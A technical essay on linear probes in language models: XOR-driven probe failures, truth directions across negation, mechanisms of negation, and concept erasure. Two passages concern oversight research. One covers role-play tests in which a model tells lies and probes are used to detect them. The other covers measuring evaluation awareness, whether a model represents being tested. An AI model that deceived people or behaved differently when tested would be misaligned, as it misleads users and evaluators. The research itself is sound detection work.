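x = a·(s_a·u_a − s_ab·u_ab) − s_b·u_b + noise

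The b term is now a constant. The difference between the class means is twice the vector in parentheses, so a mass-mean probe has weights

w = s_a·u_a − s_ab·u_ab

up to scaling. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given enough data and Gaussian noise that is equal in all directions. On new examples with b = −1, the average score is a·(s_a² + s_ab²). When b changes to +1, the XOR's contribution changes sign and the average score becomes

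a·(s_a² − s_ab²)

Because w is at right angles to u_b, the change in b has no other effect on the score. The noise in the score has a standard deviation of σ√(s_a² + s_ab²), so the accuracy after the change is

Φ((s_a² − s_ab²) / (σ√(s_a² + s_ab²)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses s_a = 2 and σ = 1.

| Salience of the XOR | Accuracy with b as in training | Accuracy with b flipped |
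|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 1.5 | 99.4% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50.0% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 8.3% |

When a and the XOR are equally salient, the probe's accuracy falls to chance once the other feature changes, as Marks argued. When a is twice as salient as the XOR, accuracy falls by less than eight percentage points. On data like the training data, accuracy rises as the XOR becomes more salient, because the XOR acts as a second copy of the signal. A high score on held-out data from the same source therefore doesn't show whether the probe will still work when the other feature changes.

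Shah had suggested two ways a probe might still work when another feature changes. It might ignore a less salient XOR entirely, which he doubted, or it might use the XOR but still classify correctly because *a* contributes more to the score. The derivation supports the second explanation. If *a* has salience 2 and the XOR has salience 1, the probe gives the XOR half the weight of *a*, and the XOR contributes a quarter as much to the score.

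Unequal noise changes the result for logistic regression, which gives more weight to directions with little noise. Suppose the saliences are still 2 and 1, but the noise along u_ab is only 0.25. Logistic regression then weights the XOR eight times as heavily as a, and flipping b lowers its accuracy to 0.4%. A mass-mean probe's weights don't depend on the noise, and its accuracy after the same flip is 93%. So for logistic regression, a low-salience XOR is harmless only if it is also fairly noisy.

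Many features are constant in real training data. Suppose there are k of them and the XOR of a with each one is as salient as a. The probe's score is then the sum of k + 1 equal contributions, and flipping one feature reverses one of them. This reduces the score to zero if k = 1, but only to 9/11 of its original size if k = 10. Flipping more features reduces it further, which matches the gradual decline that researchers usually see.

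The probe fails completely after any single feature changes only if the model also represents XORs of more than two features. If the model represents the XOR of a with every possible set of the k features, all equally salient, then flipping any one feature reverses exactly half of the contributions, and the total is zero. Marks's prediction of complete failure therefore depends on the strongest version of the hypothesis, which is impossible when there are many independent features.

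### From Alice to Bob, and from affirmative to negated

On the city statements, Marks trained a probe for label on "Alice:" statements and found that it worked well on "Bob:" statements, although other probes could read the XORs of these features almost perfectly. The two results are compatible. If label has a salience of 10, has_alice XOR label has a salience of 3, and the noise is 1, a probe can read the XOR with 99.9% accuracy, and a label probe trained only on Alice's statements still makes almost no errors on Bob's.

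Transfer from affirmative to negated statements was worse. The relevant XOR here is has_not XOR label, which is the truth of the statement without its "not". It is reasonable to expect a model to represent this prominently.

Marks and Tegmark had already seen the effect in plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. They compared the axis that separates true from false affirmative statements with the axis that does the same for negated ones. At layer 6 the two axes pointed in opposite directions, at layer 11 they were roughly at right angles, and by layer 15 they had aligned. The derivation predicts what such angles mean for a probe. If truth and the XOR have perpendicular directions, the cosine of the angle between the two axes is

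(s_a² − s_ab²) / (s_a² + s_ab²)

which is also the ratio of the probe's average score after the flip to its average score before. Opposite axes mean that the XOR dominates, perpendicular axes mean equal saliences, and aligned axes mean that truth dominates. Marks took his activations from layer 14, between the perpendicular and the aligned stage.

Marks and Tegmark suggested as a possible explanation that early layers represent something like "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it is not, so this feature correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones.

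Text probability behaves the same way. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gives it was 0.85 for the affirmative city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. For Spanish–English translations, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

To check whether truth probes merely detect likely text, the researchers trained probes on 10,000 nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. These probes did well on the affirmative translations, where likely statements tend to be true, but worse than chance on some datasets where likely statements tend to be false. The models therefore represent something about truth beyond how likely the text is.

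The reversal can occur without the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" was opposite to the direction for comparisons with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds of comparison separated along the same direction.

### Two truth directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this picture into an equation. They collected affirmative statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and the classes of animals, and added "not" to make negated versions. Their main model was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and they read the activation at the final full stop in layer 12. For a statement in dataset i, the equation is

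activation ≈ μ_i + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Each topic has separate datasets for affirmative and negated statements, so the dataset mean μ_i includes the direct effects of both topic and negation. Least squares then gives the two directions.

True statements score higher than false ones along the general truth direction, t_G, whether or not they are negated. Negation reverses this order along the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, whose coefficient τp is the XOR of truth and negation in ±1 form. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns t_G + t_P, but true and false negated statements separate along t_G − t_P, so the probe works on negated statements only if t_G is longer than t_P.

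When Bürger and colleagues held out one topic at a time, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements well, while t_P had high accuracy on affirmative statements and nearly zero on negated ones. To isolate the variation related to truth, they also averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements within each dataset, then computed the principal components of these averages. With only affirmative statements, one component explained about 60% of the variance. With both polarities, two components explained more than 60%, and their cosines with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93, respectively. The same structure appeared in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

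But the relative strength of the two directions depends heavily on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probes trained on affirmative city statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separated true from false almost perfectly on new affirmative city statements from layer 8 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, they ranked negated statements almost exactly backward, with an AUROC near 0. At layer 12, each direction explained about a third of the truth-related variance. In the middle layers, t_G became the stronger direction and the probes worked well on negated statements. The researchers concluded that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how it represents truth.

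The derivation predicts this sequence. At layer 7, where t_P explained about four times as much variance as t_G, the cosine between the affirmative and negated axes should be about −0.6, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements should swap true and false on negated ones. At layer 12, the cosine should be near zero.

The paper's description of the early probes as capturing "sentence polarity" can't be literally right, because a probe that detected only the presence of "not" would give every affirmative statement the same score, whether true or false. The results fit better with probes that capture the truth of the unnegated claim, or the "close association" that Marks and Tegmark proposed.

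### Training on both polarities

Varying b in the training data makes a mass-mean probe more robust to changes in b. If half of the examples in each class have b = +1, the XOR averages zero in both classes and drops out of the difference in means, so the probe's weights are proportional to u_a alone. With saliences of 2 and 1 and noise of 1, this probe is 97.7% accurate for either value of b, while a probe trained only on b = −1 is 98.7% accurate on that value and 91.0% accurate on b = +1. If only a tenth of the training examples have b = +1, accuracy on b = +1 is 93.1%.

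Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their negations improved transfer to other datasets. Most of the gain came from negated translations, so it partly reflects training on sentences containing the word "not". But adding "smaller than" comparisons to a training set of "larger than" comparisons also helped, even though these sentences look nothing like most of the test data. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, probes trained on both kinds of comparison were more than 95% accurate on translations.

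Directions that transferred better did not always have a larger effect on the model's output. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding the difference-in-means direction to false translations moved the model 77% of the way toward treating them as true when the direction came from affirmative city statements, and 85% when it came from both polarities. When the direction came from number comparisons, the same change in training data lowered the effect from 71% to 26%. Marks and Tegmark called this surprising and did not explain it.

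Schouten and colleagues report that Levinstein and Herrmann tested two earlier kinds of truth probe, including CCS, and found that both failed on negated statements even when the training data included them. Balancing the training data cannot create a strong, separate direction for truth if the activations lack one for that model, layer or dataset.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier, TTPD, around t_G. TTPD also fits a direction for polarity, because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It multiplies the score along t_G by the square root of the statement's length in tokens, because scores shrink in longer statements. They compared TTPD with logistic regression and CCS, which were also trained on both polarities.

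| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements on an unseen topic | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Conjunctions and disjunctions | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Lies and truthful replies in role-play | 95% | 79% | 73% |

The role-play test used scenarios such as one in which an estate agent with a sales target knows about a termite problem. One of the researchers sorted LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's replies by hand and found 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies. TTPD outperforms logistic regression mainly when the test data differs a lot from the training data. This may be because t_G is an average difference in means, which gives little weight to low-salience XORs, while logistic regression can rely heavily on them if they have little noise. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

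The lies mostly come from scenarios with an incentive to lie, so a classifier could score well by detecting the incentive. TTPD correctly classified honest replies in scenarios with such an incentive about 90% of the time, but there were only six of these replies.

### Statements joined by "and" or "or"

A probe can score well above chance on the conjunctions and disjunctions by reading only one part of each sentence. Bürger and colleagues made each part of a conjunction true with probability 1/√2 (about 71%), so that half of the conjunctions would be true. A probe that reads only the second part would then be right 79% of the time. Most of their disjunctions offer two answers, of which at most one is right ("in Malaysia or in Vietnam"), and a probe that reads only one answer would be right 75% of the time. TTPD's average of 75.1% is therefore no evidence that it detects the truth of the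 whole sentence.

The direction may be better than this accuracy suggests, because a threshold that suits simple sentences can be wrong for longer ones. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, and *Testing the Limits* reports it for conjunctions of city statements. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements transferred well to these conjunctions. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, even probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly. A probe that used only one part of the conjunction would have an AUROC of about 0.79, so these probes must detect something about the sentence as a whole. The paper also reports that Bao and colleagues (2025) found strong transfer across simple logical transformations, but weaker transfer to question-answering benchmarks.

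Bürger and colleagues looked for further truth directions by removing t_G and t_P from the training activations and fitting new ones. A direction learned from affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred. But when the training data included conjunctions, the new direction worked on both conjunctions and disjunctions, so the activations contain some extra structure for compound statements. This structure is small, since no third principal component stood out.

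Probes work less well when a statement requires counting items in a longer list. *Testing the Limits* used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. When probes were trained and tested on lists of the same length, their AUROC was near 1 for two cities and about 0.75 for five, with most of the drop between two and three. Since the probes did poorly on longer lists even when trained on them, more varied training data would probably not fix the problem.

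### Is this a new kind of failure?

Marks and Shah agreed on most of the mechanism but disagreed about what to call it. Shah thought such failures were plausible even without an explanation specific to XORs. He pointed to his work on goal misgeneralization, which is when a trained agent pursues the wrong goal in a new setting. In one example, an agent trains in a grid world that almost always contains monsters, so collecting shields is useful. When placed in a world without monsters, the agent keeps collecting shields.

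Marks regarded this as an ordinary spurious correlation. During training, shields correlate with high scores, so the agent comes to value both. He predicted that the agent would stop collecting shields if the designers changed the training environment so that shields no longer helped, even if every training world still contained monsters. In his own argument, by contrast, b is constant and has no correlation with a, yet b still affects the probe. He conceded in a footnote that this could be described as a spurious correlation between a and a XOR b, and Shah replied that he would describe it exactly that way.

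The algebra supports Shah's description. When b is always −1, the product ab equals −a, so a and the XOR are perfectly correlated in the training data. Marks's point is practical. Researchers usually look for features that correlate with the label, and that check doesn't flag a constant feature. Marks also asked how anyone could control for "arbitrary boolean functions of undesired features", and thought that researchers would mostly have to hope that these functions aren't salient. Shah expected that they aren't.

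The problem gets harder as the XORs combine more features. Balancing a feature within each class removes its XOR with a from the difference in means. For 20 unwanted features, this means balancing each of the 20, which is laborious but possible. Removing the XORs of a with two other features also requires balancing 190 pairs, and ruling out every larger XOR would require balancing more than a million combinations. If models mostly have pairwise XORs, as Shah suspected, researchers can account for the features they think of by building datasets carefully.

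Penalizing large weights favors the more salient feature, which gives the probe some additional protection against a change in b. But when noise is equal in all directions, the penalty shrinks the weights on both features by the same factor, so w keeps its direction. If the XOR needs weights 2.4 times as large, as in Newgas's toy network, flipping b still cuts the average score by about 30%. The penalty matters more when the XOR has unusually little noise, because a strong penalty pulls logistic regression toward the difference in means. In the earlier example with noise of 0.25 along u_ab, a strong penalty would raise the probe's accuracy after the flip from 0.4% to as much as 93%.

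### Features that the training data still holds constant

Training on both affirmative and negated statements still leaves other features constant. A reader of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G is a mixture that includes, for example, the XOR of "is true" and "is French". All the training statements are in English, so the derivation applies again, with language as b. A probe along t_G might fail on French text, just as a probe trained only on affirmative statements fails on negated ones.

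The reply on behalf of the paper was that nobody can rule this out, because testing every possible change is impossible. The evidence offered was that t_G still worked on new topics, new types of statement, role-play and texts that end in an exclamation mark instead of a full stop. The role-play result is the strongest evidence because so many features differ at once. It suggests that the XORs of truth with those features are weaker than truth itself, but it does not show that t_G is free of them.

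Conversations are a harder test than single statements. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie, but not across all the formats they tried.

The direction that separates right from wrong answers can also change with the type of question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed this direction separately for three benchmarks: ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU (here high-school biology) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). For each benchmark, they took the average difference between the activations of right and wrong answers to 50 questions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, every pair of directions had a cosine below 0.15 in absolute value. In Gemma-2-2B,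 some pairs were partly aligned.

The direction from ARC improved on the models' own answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related MMLU subjects but did not transfer to TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the near-right angle between the ARC and TruthfulQA directions, but the angle can't fully explain it, because the ARC and MMLU directions are also nearly perpendicular in two of the models. A small cosine can be enough for transfer if right and wrong answers are far apart relative to the noise.

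### The wording of the prompt

The instruction around a statement is another feature that most training sets hold constant. *Testing the Limits* compared bare statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". Probes trained on the two formats had low cosine similarity, while probes trained with differently worded instructions were closely aligned. For simple facts, a probe trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the instructed prompts at a few layers and then recovered. For arithmetic, it failed at the layers where the truth of bare equations first became readable, and the gap narrowed only in later layers.

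*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, August 2026) measured this kind of dependence in more detail, though for a different concept, evaluation awareness, which is whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for it by subtracting the mean activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from the mean on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, put the same task text in all of them, and computed a direction this way for each of the 36 pairs in ten models.

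Two directions from the same pair of framings, computed on separate halves of the tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, which includes pairs with one framing in common. Noël's breakdown of the variation implies a cosine of only about 0.27 for directions with no shared framing.

In four Qwen2.5 models, Noël correlated model size with how well each direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones, and the sign of the correlation also depended on the choice of framing. Changing only the ordinary-use framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Of the 36 pairs of framings, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within this range.

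These differences can arise without XORs. Every example of a test in a given pair uses the same wording, so the wording correlates perfectly with the concept, and the difference in means includes the wording's direct effect. An XOR of the concept with a task feature would be an additional problem. Noël's claim is about the measurement method and does not imply that models lack a representation of being tested. Researchers use the same method to find directions for truth, but the study's figures for evaluation awareness may not apply to truth probes.

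More examples with the same wording would do little to improve how reliably the scores distinguish one model from another. On a scale from 0 to 1, Noël estimated this reliability at 0.018 for a single pair of framings and the usual number of test items. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited pairs of framings would raise it to 0.541.

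## Where negation is represented and whether the model uses it

A probe's score describes one layer and one token position. Marks's has_not probes show only that information about "not" has reached the full stop by layer 14. The word comes several tokens earlier, so attention must have carried the information forward. The score doesn't show what path the information took or whether any later layer uses it.

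LLaMA's attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Oslo" in "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela" is exactly the same as in the affirmative statement. We therefore know without an experiment that a probe for has_not at that token can't do better than chance.

For other positions, researchers usually start with a sweep, fitting a probe at every layer and at several tokens to find where the feature is readable. A sweep can't show whether the model uses the feature, because each block adds to the residual stream and information often stays there after the model stops using it. To test for use, researchers change something inside the model and measure the effect on its output. Activation patching replaces part of an activation with what the model computed for a different prompt. Ablation switches off a component such as an attention head, and erasure removes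 a direction from the activations.

### Following "not" through Llama and Mistral

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, combine a sweep with interventions. They wrote 648 pairs of prompts from 162 questions, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is" and the same text with "indeed" instead of "not". For each prompt, they checked which of two answers, such as "dog" or "frog", the model gave a higher probability.

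Six base models were right on at least 91.8% of the positive prompts but only 45.2–57.6% of the negative ones. In at least 95% of pairs, "not" did shift the balance toward the right answer, but often too weakly to change the model's answer.

The sweep covered Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and read the last token of the negated phrase, here "amphibian". Its discriminant direction comes from a procedure with five steps:

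1. Divide the data into ten parts and hold out one part at a time.
2. At each layer, reduce the training activations to their first two principal components.
3. In that plane, use linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates prompts with "not" from prompts without it. (This is the difference in class means, corrected for the spread within each class.)
4. Keep the direction from the layer with the highest training accuracy.
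5. Project the activations from every layer onto that direction, fit a classifier for each layer on the training data, and score it on the held-out part.

Held-out accuracy was close to perfect by layer 4. A probe restricted to two dimensions has little capacity to overfit, so negation must be one of the most salient features at this token. But a direction that separates "not" from "indeed" might not respond to negation in general.

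Zhou and colleagues then restricted attention at the last token of the prompt to that token and the start of the text. In Llama, doing this in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negative prompts. Doing it around layer 17 raised accuracy, and doing it in much later layers made little difference. So "not" is readable at "amphibian" about ten layers before the attention that matters most for the answer.

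Restricting attention from a chosen layer through the last layer raised accuracy on negative prompts from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some late attention heads promote words associated with the concept, such as "frog", regardless of the "not". They chose the best starting layer using the same prompts on which they measured accuracy, so the gains are somewhat overstated, but all six models improved by at least 7.8 percentage points.

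The middle layers might produce the right answer by suppressing words related to "amphibian", or by building a representation of "not an amphibian" that promotes other animals. To compare these explanations, the researchers converted the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 into the words they most promote and suppress, and had another language model label the words. In more than 80% of examples, at least one promoted word fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". In more than 30%, at least one suppressed word was related to the original concept. Both counts peaked at layer 14.

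Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models do both, but mostly build the negated representation. The peak supports the claim that layer 14 builds it. The percentages are less informative, because the labeler needed only one match among up to 90 promoted words, and far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia".

The examples also show that adding one fixed vector for "not" can't be the whole mechanism. That vector would promote the same words every time, but "not gas" should lead to "solid" and "not in Asia" to "America". The effect of "not" has to depend on what it negates, and this kind of interaction lets linear probes read XORs.

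### Factual questions in Gemma and Qwen

*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 study of Gemma-3 and Qwen3, found that negation also affects factual answers indirectly. It first merges with information about the relation, such as "the capital of", and then reaches the final position in the middle-to-late layers. There it turns the model away from the original answer, partly by reducing attention to the subject.

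Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured a similar route in more detail in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*. Their 105,048 pairs include "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, repeated an originally correct answer to the negated question in 37–71% of cases. They did so more often when they had been more confident in that answer.

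In Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues patched one attention route at a time and measured how much the balance between the two answers shifted. Information about negation mainly moved to the words for the relation in layers 8–11, then from those words and other tokens to the final token in layers 22–25. The direct route from "not" to the final token had an effect of only 1.3%.

At the final token, negation shifted the activation in a similar direction across questions. At layer 22, the individual shifts had an average cosine of 0.853 with their mean. Subtracting the mean shift around layer 25 restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is good causal evidence that the model uses a shared negation direction, although the analysis covers only questions where negation had worked. The answers that didn't revert are hard to interpret because information about the negation could still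 reach later layers from other tokens.

Yoon and colleagues then examined the effects of the shift. One attention head in layer 31 attends to the tokens that identify the answer, such as "Spain". When the model handled the negated question correctly, these tokens' share of the head's attention dropped from 36.3% to 8.6%. When it repeated its original answer, the share started at 38.1% and was still 17.2% after negation. Certain feed-forward neurons also promoted an alternative from the right category, such as "Paris" for cities. This alternative was often similar regardless of the original answer, so the mechanism can fail when the neurons promote the answer the model should avoid.

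Interventions on the failed cases support this account. Doubling the change in the selected neurons reduced the share of repeated answers from 100% to 58.6%. Removing what the selected heads took from the answer tokens reduced it only to 94.9%.

### GPT-2 Small

In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 sentence pairs from eight templates and used 1,340 pairs about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") for their causal tests. Their score is the log probability of a target word after the affirmative text minus its log probability after the negated text. They patched the model's run on the negated text by replacing attention outputs at the last token with those from the affirmative text. The effects of patching were concentrated in layers 4–6, especially in two heads.

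The score is hard to interpret. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive value as a failure, but a model that handles negation correctly can also produce one. For example, adding "not" to "Paris is the capital of" should make the target "France" less likely, which gives a positive value. The direction of the patching effect is also puzzling. Patching in every activation from the affirmative text would make the score zero, but patching the top heads raised it further for the ability sentences, whose average score is 0.96.

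These heads affect the target word, but it is less clear that they represent negation. On xNot360, a separate set of 360 sentence pairs, switching them off lowered the average score only from 0.762 to 0.755.

*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, found that GPT-2 Small was near chance on synthetic logic tasks and seemed to rely on which words were present, which is another reason for caution. In the much larger Gemma-2-27B, tested on invented words, the paper found a small set of layer 10 features that responded to "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". Changing these features inverted the model's logical state. This is stronger evidence of a general representation of negation than a probe trained only on "not" can provide.

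### Where the studies agree

| Study | Model | Where "not" goes first | Layers that matter at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | the negated phrase, by layer 4 | around 14 |
| Yoon and colleagues | Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | the words for the relation, layers 8–11 | 22–25 |
| Al Mofael and colleagues | GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | not tested | 4–6 |

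In all three models, the important layers at the final token are near the middle of the network. In the two larger models, "not" first changes the representation of the words it applies to.

The main disagreement is about why models fail. Zhou and colleagues blame late attention heads that work against a correct representation, while Yoon and colleagues blame a correction that is too weak or favors the wrong alternative. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this disagreement. Almost any other city is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a default alternative usually works, but "A material that is not biodegradable" requires an answer that depends on the negated property.

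These three studies measure a model's next-word predictions after an unfinished text or a question, so they don't establish what a model does with negation at the full stop of a complete statement, where Marks placed his probes.

### Readable information that the output doesn't depend on

The arithmetic study by Darade and Thorat is a clear example of why a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In their ten-layer network, probes could read an intermediate quotient at the token for the digit position, D, but the answer positions took only D from that token, not the quotient.

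The output depended most on an early state of that token, before layer 2, where the quotient was most readable. Blocking the answer positions from reading the token in layers 4–9 left accuracy at 99.75%, and blocking layers 2–9 left it at 91%. Also blocking layer 1, where attention reads what layer 0 has produced, reduced it to 35%. Darade and Thorat also searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task, and found that about a fifth of the candidates were enough for 93.4% accuracy. These connections carried the three inputs to the answer positions mostly separately.

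A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so a calculation that helps at the answer positions may also run at positions where the model doesn't use the result. This is one possible explanation for the unused quotient. Training also did little to make the quotient readable at this token, closing at most a third of the gap between the probes' score in the untrained network and a perfect score.

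Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a similar separation in language models. They traced which internal features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word, then removed the features that contributed to only one of the two. For a toxicity probe in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that contributed only to the score lowered its average from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed the word every time and barely affected the score.

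Part of this separation comes from the selection, which excluded features that appeared on both lists. Removing those shared features lowered the toxicity score by 66 and changed the next word in 38% of cases. The separation was weaker for truth, where removing the probe's own features changed the next word in 25% of cases. A feature that doesn't affect the next word may still affect a later one.

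Removing a direction can change a model's output without supporting the proposed explanation. *Copying Before Suppression (2026)* examines a small model that does worse than chance at choosing between names. One possible cause was a direction that encodes whether a name has already appeared. If it caused the errors, subtracting it should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%. Testing whether a model uses a direction therefore requires a prediction of how removing it should change the output.

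### Erasing a concept from every layer

Erasure can test whether a model needs a feature without first identifying the components that handle it. In *LEACE (2023)*, Belrose and colleagues used their erasure method to remove part of speech, such as noun or verb, from one layer of BERT at a time. This damaged word prediction most at layer 11, although probes detected part of speech best in earlier layers. With iterative nullspace projection, the damage peaked at layer 6. But that method removed 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, so much of the damage may have had nothing to do with part of speech.

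Later layers may also reconstruct a feature that is missing from one layer. Belrose and colleagues therefore introduced concept scrubbing, which erases it from the input to every layer:

1. Fit LEACE on the input to the first layer and apply the edit.
2. Run the first layer on the edited activations.
3. Fit a new LEACE edit on the result, apply it, and continue to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. Edits fitted separately on the original model might not remove the feature from the changed activations.

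The table shows how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column is for predictions based only on how common each token is.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 2.66 |
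| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The direction of the result is convincing, but its size is hard to interpret because two of the scrubbed Pythia models in the table did worse than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't do that, so the edits probably disrupted other things.

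One likely reason is that the erasure also damages correlated features, since part of speech is related to many other properties of a word. Random directions are a weak control for this because they usually contain much less of the activation's variation. The result also depends on the erasure method. The older method SAL raised the figure for LLaMA 7B to 3.24, almost twice the figure with LEACE.

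Surviving nonlinear information causes the opposite error. If someone scrubbed has_not from every layer and the output stayed the same, the model might still be using negation, because a feed-forward block could recover has_not from the surviving XORs. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it is intractable in general to stop every nonlinear function from recovering a feature without destroying other information. They also call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech, and negation would be a natural choice.

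### The closest test of an XOR

In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) tested whether two models use a variable that is XOR with yes and no swapped. Each prompt gives some assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model must classify the claim as true, false or undetermined. If an assumption describes the same event as the claim, the claim is true when both or neither contain "not". Doan and colleagues call this agreement relative polarity.

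Their method, distributed alignment search, learns a set of directions from the effect of patching them. With P as the projection onto 64 learned directions, the edit is

x′ = x + P(x_source − x)

where x_source is the activation from another prompt. The training adjusts the directions until the answer changes as it should if only relative polarity had changed. The controls use new events. Patching from a prompt with one negation flipped must reverse the answer, while patching from a prompt with both flipped must leave it alone. A set of directions that carried only one of the two negations would fail.

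In Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, the edit produced the expected answer at least 99.3% of the time, even on the hardest control. Using directions for the individual negations instead produced it 68–88% of the time at the end of the claim and 13–52% at the answer position. The models seem to combine the two negations near the end of the claim and then rely mainly on the result. The directions for relative polarity were learned from "did not" but also worked for "failed to".

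The output also depends on these directions. On natural sentence pairs, deleting them reduced the effect of polarity by 81.0% in Phi-4 Mini and 56.1% in Qwen3-8B. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by 2.8% and 1.6%.

But when the events match, relative polarity is the same as the answer, so the 64 directions might represent "true" and "false" rather than a comparison of negations. If they represented the comparison, patching from a prompt with the same relative polarity but no matching event should have left the answer unchanged. It did so in at most 13.5% of cases, which supports the doubt. The task also requires this XOR, whereas has_alice XOR has_not has no known use.

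### A test for unrelated features

A test of has_alice XOR has_not could remove only the joint effect of the name and the negation. Let μ₊₋ be the mean activation when has_alice is true and has_not is false, and name the other three means in the same way. The joint component is

m = (μ₊₊ − μ₊₋ − μ₋₊ + μ₋₋)/4

With a and b coded as ±1, the edit x′ = x − ab·m moves the four means to the corners of a parallelogram without changing the average effects of the name and the negation. The means used to compute m should come from separate texts, because otherwise errors in m would be fitted to the activations being tested.

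The rest of the model then runs on the edited activation. For each possible next token, let ℓ be the raw score the model gives it, averaged over the texts in each combination. The joint effect on the output is

I = ℓ₊₊ − ℓ₊₋ − ℓ₋₊ + ℓ₋₋

The quantity I is zero if the name and the negation affect the score independently. If the model uses the joint component, the edit should bring I closer to zero, and subtracting 2ab·m should push it toward the opposite sign. Random vectors of the same length should have much less effect. If I doesn't change, later layers either ignore the joint component or can recompute the joint effect from the two separate features.

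A change in I would not show that the model uses an XOR, because AND has a joint component too. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, which learned only ANDs, the edit would damage the output even though the task didn't require an XOR. Doan and colleagues' control with both negations flipped can help distinguish the two, because changing both the name and the negation leaves their XOR the same but can change their AND. If the output depends on the XOR, patching the relevant directions from a text that differs in both should have no effect.

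No one appears to have published this test on two unrelated features. It would require little more than the texts and open model that Marks used.
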